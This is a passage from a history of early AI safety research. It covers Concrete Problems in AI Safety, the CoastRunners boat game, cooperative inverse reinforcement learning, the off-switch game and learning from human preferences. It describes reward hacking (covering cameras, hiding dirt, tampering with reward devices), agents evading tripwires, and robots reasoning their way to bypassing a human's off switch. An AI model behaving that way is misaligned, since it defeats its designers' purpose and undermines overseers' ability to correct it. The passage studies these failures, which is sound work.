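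Half of the researchers surveyed thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and a 20% chance of an extremely good one. In answer to a more general question, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted it to give less. These answers don't show support for work on superintelligence in particular, because research on minimising risks could also mean safer cars or fairer court software.

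Grace and colleagues had funding from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, all of which wanted people to take the risk seriously. Dafoe, one of Grace's co-authors, had also written the reply to Etzioni with Russell. But the respondents did not know the topic in advance, and Grace and colleagues included the 63%, the result least welcome to the funders, in the supplementary tables.

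Official reports also judged the work premature. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Eric Horvitz had set up at Stanford in 2014, published its first report in September 2016. Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired the panel of 17, which included Brooks and Etzioni. The panel considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to do so soon. They also warned that public fear and suspicion of AI could slow the technology down or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe.

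The panel's finding is compatible with nearly everything Russell and Bostrom had written, since neither had called the threat imminent. The study also stops at 2030, so it offers little evidence on whether a problem that may take decades to solve deserves attention now. In its own report on AI in October, the White House advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. It added that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, a view Amodei could have shared.

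*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, had already questioned whether there was a real controversy. It listed respected AI researchers who took the risk seriously and compared their views with those of the best-known sceptics. According to the post, both groups thought that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and that a few bright people should start working on the problem. This described LeCun and Ng fairly well, but not Brooks, who thought the worry a waste of time.

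Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, also came to see the work as premature. In early 2015 a commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* still counted him, with LeCun and Ng, among the most outspoken people who thought the risk was overhyped, although he had signed the open letter from Puerto Rico that January. David Krueger, who was studying in Montreal, remembers that Bengio at first regarded the fear of losing control of AI as nonsense. By about 2016 Bengio thought the concern was valid and that it was probably good for a few people to work on it, but that researchers had more pressing problems and should not worry about it yet.

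## 2016: the paper Concrete Problems in AI Safety

On 21 June 2016, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes five ways a machine learning system could cause unintended harm and suggests experiments on each. Andrew Ng had said that he did not know how to work productively on the danger of evil AI, but researchers could work on these problems without believing in superintelligence.

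The paper defines an "accident" as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". This covers both Google's photo app and Bostrom's paperclip machine, but not deliberate harm. Amodei and colleagues preferred to discuss ordinary systems because they thought extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

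"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, the number the system learns to maximise, which leads to negative side effects and reward hacking. Or the designer may have a good way to judge the results that takes too much time or money to use often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Even with the right objective, a system can do harm because it has not learned enough, either while it experiments (safe exploration) or when it meets something new (distributional shift). The paper illustrates all five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

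### The vase

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates negative side effects with a robot that has to carry a box across a room where a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will knock the vase over whenever this saves time. The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible disruption. This is Russell's problem of the variables that an objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings the way they like them.

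They also noticed that very different tasks have similar side effects. A robot that paints walls and one that mops floors should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a single general remedy might work for both. One candidate is an impact penalty, which changes the robot's score to

task reward − λ · d(s, s₀).

Here s is the state of the room after the robot has acted, s₀ is the state of the room at the start, d measures the difference between them, and λ sets how much the difference matters.

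To take invented numbers, suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses half a point for every second it takes. The direct route breaks the vase and takes four seconds, so it is worth 8 points. The detour takes six seconds, so it is worth 7. Let d be the number of objects the robot has moved or broken. Then d is 2 for the direct route, which changes the box and the vase, and 1 for the detour, which changes only the box.

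| Strength of penalty (λ) | Direct route | Detour | Doing nothing | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | takes the detour |
| 8 | −8 | −1 | 0 | stays where it is |

With these numbers, the penalty works only if λ is between 1 and 7. The designer has to choose λ and decide what counts as a change, but doesn't have to mention vases.

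Comparing the room with its starting state also has a serious flaw, because if a colleague moves a chair, the robot has a reason to stop her or to put the chair back. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still can be harmful, for example when the robot is already holding something heavy. The measure d is also a problem, since a spinning fan counts as either constantly changing or not changing at all, depending on how the designer describes it.

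Another idea was to penalise the power to cause side effects, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure called empowerment captures how precisely an agent's actions control its future surroundings, but it is a poor measure of impact. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. A robot could even reduce its empowerment by smashing the vase now, which would remove the option of breaking it later.

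### Closed eyes

Amodei and colleagues use the term reward hacking for finding an easy solution that maximises the stated objective but defeats its purpose. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, the robot can earn the full reward by switching off its camera. If the designer rewards it for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes to clean up.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that reward hacking has causes besides careless design. A robot can never observe "a clean office" directly, so the designer has to reward what its sensors report. Goodhart's law also applies. Robots that clean well may use a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. When a neural network judges the results, the robot may find adversarial examples that fool it. A physical device computes the reward, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with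 that device, as Omohundro's chess robot might with its register of wins. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

One proposed defence is to combine several rewards, for instance by counting only the lowest, but this helps only if the measures don't share a blind spot. A camera and a dirt sensor in the floor might each score an office's cleanliness out of 10, with the robot receiving the lower score. If the robot cleans properly, they might report 9 and 8, so it gets 8. If it covers the camera instead, they report 10 and 1, so it gets 1. But if it sweeps the dirt into a cupboard where neither device can detect it, both report 10 and the robot gets 10.

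Amodei and colleagues also suggested tripwires, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that raise an alarm if exploited. They acknowledged that a capable enough agent might recognise and avoid a tripwire while doing harm in less obvious ways. They knew that reinforcement learners already exploited glitches to win video games, and within months OpenAI had an example from a boat-racing game.

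### Wrappers and telephones

Scalable oversight means getting good behaviour from a system when people can check only a small part of what it does. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. The robot could ask everybody in the office about every object, but answering could take people as much work as cleaning the office themselves. In a podcast interview with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Dario Amodei gave the harder case of a concert ticket, which is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after.

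The paper's main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward for only a few of its attempts, or episodes, rather than for all of them as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Its designers still judge it on every episode. If it ignored the episodes with no visible reward, it would learn very slowly. The aim is for the agent to learn almost as fast as if it had seen every reward.

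One way to do this is to train a second model to predict the missing rewards. Suppose the robot cleans the office 100 times, and its owner thoroughly inspects ten of the results and scores them out of 10. After every cleaning, the owner also glances in and says whether the room looks clean. The inspected cleanings averaged 8 points when the owner said yes and 3 when the owner said no. The robot can then estimate a score of 8 or 3 for each of the other 90 cleanings and learn from all 100, giving the estimates less weight than the real scores. It might later find that visible dirt predicts the owner's answer, and then the owner wouldn't need to glance in. In a more ambitious version, the robot chooses which cleanings the owner should inspect.

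Amodei and colleagues hoped that this would also encourage honesty. A robot that hides dirt under the rug gets a "yes" from the owner but a low score at the next inspection, which makes the owner's quick answers a worse guide to the real reward. The robot therefore has a reason to keep those answers accurate. This argument assumes that a thorough inspection would find the dirt. It also fails if the robot can tell in advance which cleanings the owner will inspect, because it could then be honest only on those.

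"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed starting with very simple tests, such as balancing a pole while seeing the reward in only 10% of the episodes. The next tests could be Atari games in which the agent rarely receives the score as a number and has to learn to read it off the screen.

### The wet mop

Safe exploration means learning about the world without doing anything disastrous. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try things it does not understand. A cleaning robot can usefully experiment with ways to mop, but it should not push a wet mop into an electrical socket. DeepMind's Atari player began by choosing every action at random, and the worst outcome was a lost game, but a robot helicopter that did the same would crash.

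Engineers usually handled this by writing special rules. A helicopter program, for example, might override the learner and climb whenever the ground is too close. This works well if the designers can foresee everything that could go wrong, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could for a system that runs a power grid.

A more general method lets the agent experiment only where a trusted program could still rescue it. Suppose the program needs 30 metres of height to pull a helicopter out of a dive, and an experiment can lose at most 20 metres before the program takes over. Above 50 metres, the agent can try any action. The method is only as reliable as these two figures, which come from a model of how the helicopter flies. Agents can also explore in simulation, or learn first from human demonstrations. Researchers had already studied safe exploration more than any of the paper's other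 four problems, but they had tested few of their methods with deep networks.

### From the factory to the office

Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions that differ from those it was trained on. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors, for example, may use chemicals that ruin an office carpet, or try to wash a pet with soap if it has never seen one. Such shifts had already caused trouble for image classifiers. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in a new setting to perform well often and to detect when it was performing badly.

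They had seen the problem in their own work on speech recognition. A recogniser might be trained on recordings that are 95% quiet and 5% noisy, and get 4% of the words wrong in quiet recordings and 40% in noisy ones. A test on recordings with the same mix would give an error rate of 5.8%. If half of its users were in noisy places, the average error rate across all users would be 22%.

A standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies the influence of each training example x by

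p\*(x) / p₀(x),

where p₀(x) is how common such examples are in training and p\*(x) is how common they are in use. Noisy recordings get a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and quiet ones a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The weighted error rate comes out at 22%, and the designers can use the same weights to retrain the recogniser. But if only one recording in a thousand were noisy, each would get a weight of 500, and the estimate would depend on a handful of examples. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings. Nobody can check this without labelled data from the new setting, so the system could fail without any warning.

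Amodei and colleagues were more excited about what a system could do once it noticed that a situation was beyond its abilities. It could ask a person for help, or move closer to someone it could not hear. As far as they knew, hardly anyone had worked on this.

### A paper with a political purpose

Amodei and Olah had desks next to each other at Google Brain. In a recorded conversation between Anthropic's founders, Amodei recalls that he started on the paper partly to avoid another project he has since forgotten. He told Baum that when he looked for existing research on accidents, he found it scattered across largely unrelated parts of the literature. Much of it also predated the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted one paper that reviewed this work and set an agenda for further research.

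Another founder, evidently Olah, describes the paper as "almost a kind of political project". Few people in machine learning took safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that researchers would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. Olah talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. Amodei and Olah wrote the paper with Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Steinhardt and Christiano had already written informally about AI safety, and parts of the paper drew on their posts.

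The authors consulted widely. In the acknowledgements, they thank Jeff Dean of Google, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Shane Legg of DeepMind, as well as Karnofsky, Krueger, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI.

### The reception

Google presented the paper as a change of tone from earlier discussion of AI safety, most of which Olah (2016) described as "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on the company's research blog. He called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) addressed Ng's objection almost directly, noting that many machine learning researchers had "wondered just how much safety research can be done today". It said that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, the laboratory's toolkit for testing reinforcement learners.

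Newspapers had just reported on Armstrong and Orseau's work on interruptible learners. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* called that work a "kill switch for rogue AI systems" and noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came barely two weeks later. Amodei was pleasantly surprised by the coverage, which mostly portrayed serious engineers working out what could go wrong.

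Much of the praise came from people with ties to the authors. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone, but she had commented on a draft. Karnofsky (2016), in a post with the same title as the paper, recommended it as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund, and disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation. Oren Etzioni's approval is better evidence that the paper had reached beyond the authors' circle. Three months before he published his poll against Bostrom, he told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that vagueness had bothered critics like Etzioni, and that the paper helped because a researcher could write another paper on any of its problems.

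### Workshops in New York and Barcelona

Two days after the paper appeared, Steinhardt and five others held the workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML in New York. They had planned it independently of the paper's publication, since Steinhardt had sent out the call for papers (*CfP*, 2016) in early April. In it, he asked how people could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would continue to. The workshop was one of a dozen at ICML that day (*All workshops at a glance*, 2016). Two of its organisers, Taylor and Andrew Critch, worked at MIRI, and a third, Thomas Dietterich, was a former president of AAAI.

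Steinhardt helped to organise a second *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* workshop, held at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December. The workshop's description mentions self-driving cars and surgical assistants but not superintelligence, in keeping with Steinhardt's 2014 advice to MIRI. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-sponsored the workshop and counted 29 papers. CSER valued such events partly because they gave safety researchers somewhere to publish. Ian Goodfellow spoke about adversarial examples, and the roboticist Anca Dragan gave a talk called *Learning Reliable Objectives*.

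*AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) selected the papers relevant to long-term safety, several of which dealt with the five problems. At the workshop, Zachary Lipton and colleagues showed how a learner like DeepMind's Atari player can forget to avoid disasters. Once it avoids them, it stops seeing examples of them and eventually repeats the mistake. Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", added a second model to estimate how likely each situation is to end in catastrophe within a certain number of steps. Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that learns its reward function from people while trying to maximise it, which gives it an incentive to manipulate what they teach it.

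In the conference's main programme, Matteo Turchetta and colleagues presented a method for an agent to explore unknown surroundings without getting into a situation it cannot escape. At a workshop on deep reinforcement learning, Chelsea Finn and colleagues presented what Krakovna called the first tractable algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues had proposed that problem six months earlier as a path to scalable oversight. Krakovna was pleased but wanted more variety, because most of the papers she had chosen were about inferring a reward function from human behaviour.

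Nearly 6,000 people attended NIPS that year, so 29 workshop papers were a small part of the conference, but they gave researchers a respectable way to present safety work. The founder who called *Concrete Problems* a political project says that its list of problems "hasn't held up that well", because they were not really the right ones. But he thinks the paper was a pretty important moment in building a consensus that the subject was real. However, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, noted that the field "still lacks a general consensus on its research problems".

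### What about powerful AI?

MIRI called the agenda "very promising" in its newsletter, but its own priorities were different. Five weeks after the paper came out, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compared the agenda with MIRI's own two. According to MIRI, Amodei and colleagues started with the long-term problems most applicable to existing systems, because these were easiest to connect with other research. MIRI's older agenda started with the least understood problems, because these would probably take the most work and could change researchers' overall understanding.

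In a chart in the same post, decision theory, logical uncertainty and trust in a successor have no counterpart among the paper's five problems. The chart also shows no counterpart for a topic from MIRI's new agenda, how to build systems that have no incentive to deceive their operators or compete with them for resources. Such incentives had been the central worry since Omohundro. Amodei and colleagues mention shutdown in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right".

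In the interview with Baum, Amodei answered that Bostrom's scenarios are what happens when an extremely powerful system has the same problems as the cleaning robot, especially side effects and reward hacking. He did not rule out such scenarios and was glad that somebody was thinking about them. He called his disagreement "more tactical". He thought researchers learn fastest when they can guess how a system will fail, test it, find that they were half right, and try again, which they could do only with systems that existed.

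The answer is convincing for reward hacking, because a robot that covers its camera and a superintelligence that seizes control of its reward exploit the same kind of mistake. It is less convincing for Bostrom's treacherous turn, since no system in 2016 could have attempted one. Amodei and colleagues were aware of this difficulty, as their remark about tripwires shows, but none of their proposed experiments could have tested it.

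### The driver and the company

A different criticism came from people who studied AI products in use. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, looked for real cases of three of the five problems. For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, whose makers collected data on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the driver who was supposed to step in was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review what their drivers did but rarely did so, and the National Transportation Safety Board criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

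A Tesla on Autopilot had crashed in Florida two years earlier, killing its driver, after the software failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but did not. Investigators blamed his overreliance on the automation and a design that did too little to keep him attentive. In both cases, the people involved did not use an existing safety mechanism. Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety research paid too much attention to the designer's control over the system and too little to engineering practice, management and the people affected.

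The 2020 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" illustrated scalable oversight with a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients. The paper's example of side effects was a contest in which Netflix released customers' viewing records to improve its recommendations, which led to a privacy lawsuit. The paper argued that such harm is often not accidental, because a company may know that its product hurts other people and go ahead anyway.

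Some of these cases fit the paper's categories only loosely. The Uber car was not experimenting with an unfamiliar manoeuvre, and Netflix, not its software, released the records. The poor fit partly supports Raji and Dobbe, since it suggests that serious real-world failures often fall outside the five problems. But they hand-picked three topics, which isn't enough to show how often this happens. They also left out reward hacking and distributional shift, although a white lorry against a bright sky may well be an example of distributional shift.

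Dobbe (2025) gave the argument a theoretical basis in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He was responding to an international report by 96 experts, but his objection also applies to the 2016 paper. He drew on system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. The whole can be unsafe even if a component is reliable. For example, facial recognition that works perfectly can help a government persecute a minority. It can also be safe with an unreliable component, since pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts if they have training and up-to-date measurements. By this standard, judging whether a cleaning robot is safe requires knowing who works in the office and who has the authority to switch the robot off.

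Amodei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They listed privacy, fairness, security and policy as related problems, wrote that they strongly supported work on them, and warned that their own methods could not replace extensive testing. Amodei told Baum that research depends on specialisation, and that he did not mind if many people in the field left social effects to others, as long as enough people worked on them. This is a fair defence of a paper about machine learning, but it does not ensure that a company like Uber will listen to the other specialists.

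Technical and institutional remedies also depend on each other. If Uber's software had recognised the woman in time, the driver's looking at a phone would have mattered much less. Amodei and colleagues expected more and more systems to act without anyone watching, which makes safety depend more on the software. But somebody still has to decide whether the software is ready for the road, as Uber's managers did.

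## 2016 to 2018: experiments with reward and human feedback

In the two years after the list of five problems appeared, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley began to build and test remedies. Open Philanthropy had funded the Berkeley centre, hoping that a university base would establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to work on it.

The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were tiny. Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, and a year later he said in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) that its safety team was "so far, myself and Paul Christiano". A third researcher was about to join them, and OpenAI had about 55 people in total. DeepMind's safety team was only slightly larger at the end of 2016.

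Amodei told Wiblin that most of his colleagues thought safety worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. Andrew Ng had raised the same objection, but these colleagues worked at a laboratory that was trying to build human-level AI. When Amodei and Christiano showed them results, some were convinced. Others said the work was ordinary machine learning and they could not see its connection to human-level AI. Amodei accepted that they might be right, in which case he would have done some useful machine learning and people would have to work on safety later. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a talk with him that month, records a similar view, that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems.

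OpenAI and DeepMind shared their safety research, partly to avoid a race to release systems before they were shown to be safe. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, kept returning to how the laboratory could raise more money and win.

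### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Amodei and his OpenAI colleague Jack Clark, describes an experiment with *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The game was available through Universe, an OpenAI program that let AI systems play games in a web browser. Players are supposed to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress along it. The team assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and used the game to measure how well reinforcement learners could race.

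The trained boat never finished the race. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) later explained the failure as a faulty shaping reward. Shaping rewards are points given on the way to a goal, so that a learner doesn't have to reach the goal by luck before it learns anything. They are harmless if they measure progress and the learner loses them when it goes back. For example, if a boat's reward is the change in the percentage of the course it has completed, a circle that takes it from 40% to 42% and back earns +2 and then −2, for a total of zero. In *CoastRunners*, the boat gained points by hitting targets and never lost them, so it could keep earning points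 by repeating the same circle.

That remedy is simple once somebody has seen how the boat behaves. But Amodei and his colleagues did not foresee reward hacking in their own test, even though he had described it in print six months earlier. He told Wiblin that people can think they understand a reward function from looking at it, then get behaviour very different from what they expected.

Amodei and Clark proposed three alternatives. The boat could imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish, people could judge a few of its attempts, or it could infer the usual aim of a race from many similar games. They pointed out that the third approach could fail too, because if driving off the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, a system might learn that it never matters much. In all three proposals, the machine would learn its goal instead of relying on a programmer's formula,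 an idea the group at Berkeley had already begun to study mathematically.

### Paperclips and staples

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for working out what somebody wants from what they do. It assumes that their behaviour is close to optimal and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Russell and Andrew Ng developed the idea around 2000.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to give a robot its goals. First, a robot that watches someone get their morning coffee might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, experts at work are often poor teachers. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

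"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows her preferences, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises these probabilities as it watches her. The robot needs to learn what she wants to do well, and both do better if it learns quickly. This gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the reward doesn't explicitly include either.

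In the main example of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then works alone and makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Considering only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she chose what was best for her own turn would then infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, the robot infers that she likes them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

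"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) includes an example in which a person makes a few paperclips or staples to show a robot which she prefers. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot does not know θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that her best strategy is to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Designers should therefore not expect users to act as experts would when simply doing the task, because sensible users will exaggerate and simplify to be understood.

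They also ran a test on a simulated map with areas of high and low reward. A program played the human and steered for the first half of the time. The robot then had to collect reward from a random starting point. When the program went straight to the best area and stayed there, the robot learned where that area was and little else. When the program took a route designed to teach, which included a second good area, the robot learned much more of the map. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the teaching route gave better results on every measure.

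No people took part in this experiment, and real people may not teach in the mathematically optimal way. The calculations were also slow. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a method fast enough for a small cooking task, in which the human sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would mislead the robot about the recipe. It says the method was still far from handling real-world problems.

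### The off-switch game

The same four researchers used this kind of game to revisit MIRI's shutdown problem. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot considering an action can switch itself off, act immediately without giving the human a chance to stop it, or announce its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but only she knows what the action is worth to her.

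Suppose a robot estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot first asks a human, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, because she would use it only to prevent the bad outcome.

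Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If U is the value of the action, asking a perfectly rational human is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of acting without asking or of switching itself off, the robot's other two options. It is strictly more than either if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. MIRI's correcting term had at best made a machine indifferent to its button, while here the robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone. This incentive depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about U. If lightning operated the switch at random, waiting for it would never be better than the best of the other options.

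The result changes when people make mistakes. The table adds a human who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time and a second plan that the robot has much less uncertainty about.

| | Doubtful plan | Promising plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is worth +10 | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that it is worth −20 | 40% | 5% |
| Value of acting immediately | −2 | 8.5 |
| Value of switching itself off | 0 | 0 |
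| Value of asking someone who is always right | 6 | 9.5 |
| Value of asking someone who is wrong 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

With the promising plan, the robot does better by bypassing this human, and it will bypass her whenever it expects her to be wrong more than about 9.5% of the time. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They used a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. In the extreme case, a robot that is certain of its plan's value will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes.

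Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with almost no information about what its owner wants cannot identify which action is worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of possible actions.

The main objection is that every number in the table comes from the robot's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If the designers have told the robot that people misuse the switch one time in five, it goes ahead with the promising plan even if the plan is in fact a disaster and the human would certainly notice. Learning more may not help. If every reward function the robot considers leaves out something that people care about, further observation can make it more confident in a wrong answer, and its reason to ask disappears as its confidence grows. Soares and colleagues had already raised a similar objection.

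Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case where the robot's model of people is wrong to future work. They also acknowledged that in their game the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The off-switch game shows that a machine needs no special rule to accept correction, provided that its model of people is roughly right. But designers then have to write down how people's behaviour relates to what those people want, which may be just as hard a problem.

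### Teaching a backflip

The most influential experiment of the period also used a reward learned from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate or define it. Three of the researchers worked at OpenAI, including Amodei, and three at DeepMind, including Shane Legg. Amodei explained the purpose to Wiblin with the example of a good conversation. He said that a short rule for one would leave out most of what matters, and that a programmer who tried to include everything would almost certainly make mistakes.

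Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The system acts in a game or simulation and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equal or impossible to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these answers to predict the reward.

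The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If these numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, and Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person will choose the first clip. The training penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.3, if the person chooses the first clip and −ln(0.27), or about 1.3, if they choose the second. Training then adjusts the two totals to make the person's answer more likely. Christiano and his colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

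"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) first tested its method on tasks that already had a reward function, but hid that function from the system. In eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, training on 700 human comparisons per task worked almost as well as ordinary training with the true reward. Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and took three to five seconds per answer.

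The seven Atari games were harder. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen and collected 5,500 comparisons for each game. The system made substantial progress on most of them. On the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard method trained on the true score, because people rewarded every step towards overtaking a car, while the standard method rarely overtook one by chance. On Q\*bert, it never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because such short clips of that game are confusing.

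Nobody had a reward function for the backflip. Some of the researchers themselves spent less than an hour comparing 900 pairs of clips of a simulated one-legged robot, and it learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat this consistently. With 800 comparisons, they taught another robot to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, they taught the Enduro player to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the scenery disrupted its driving.

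Researchers had trained machines with human feedback before, but on much simpler tasks. The system built by Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of its experience. They estimated that 5,000 human comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, against $25 for the computing, so human time was no longer the main obstacle. This was progress on scalable oversight, at least for behaviour that people can judge at a glance.

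"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes what happened when researchers collected all the human comparisons at the start, so that the reward model was trained only on an untrained player's behaviour. In Pong, some systems learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They were exploiting a gap in the learned reward, much as the boat in CoastRunners had exploited the points for hitting targets. In the normal set-up, people kept judging new clips as the behaviour changed, which prevented this problem.

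People can also reward only what they can see. The original robotics tasks penalised straining the joints, but the researchers removed the penalty because strain is invisible in a video. They told the contractors to judge only what they saw and to choose the clip "in which better things happen". A robot trained this way learns behaviour that looks good. This matters little for a backflip, where looking good is almost the same as being good, but it matters for a plan whose flaws only an expert would notice.

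*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined human comparisons of an agent's behavior with examples of human play. DeepMind made learned reward the basis of a research agenda, and researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019.

### Eight problems on a grid

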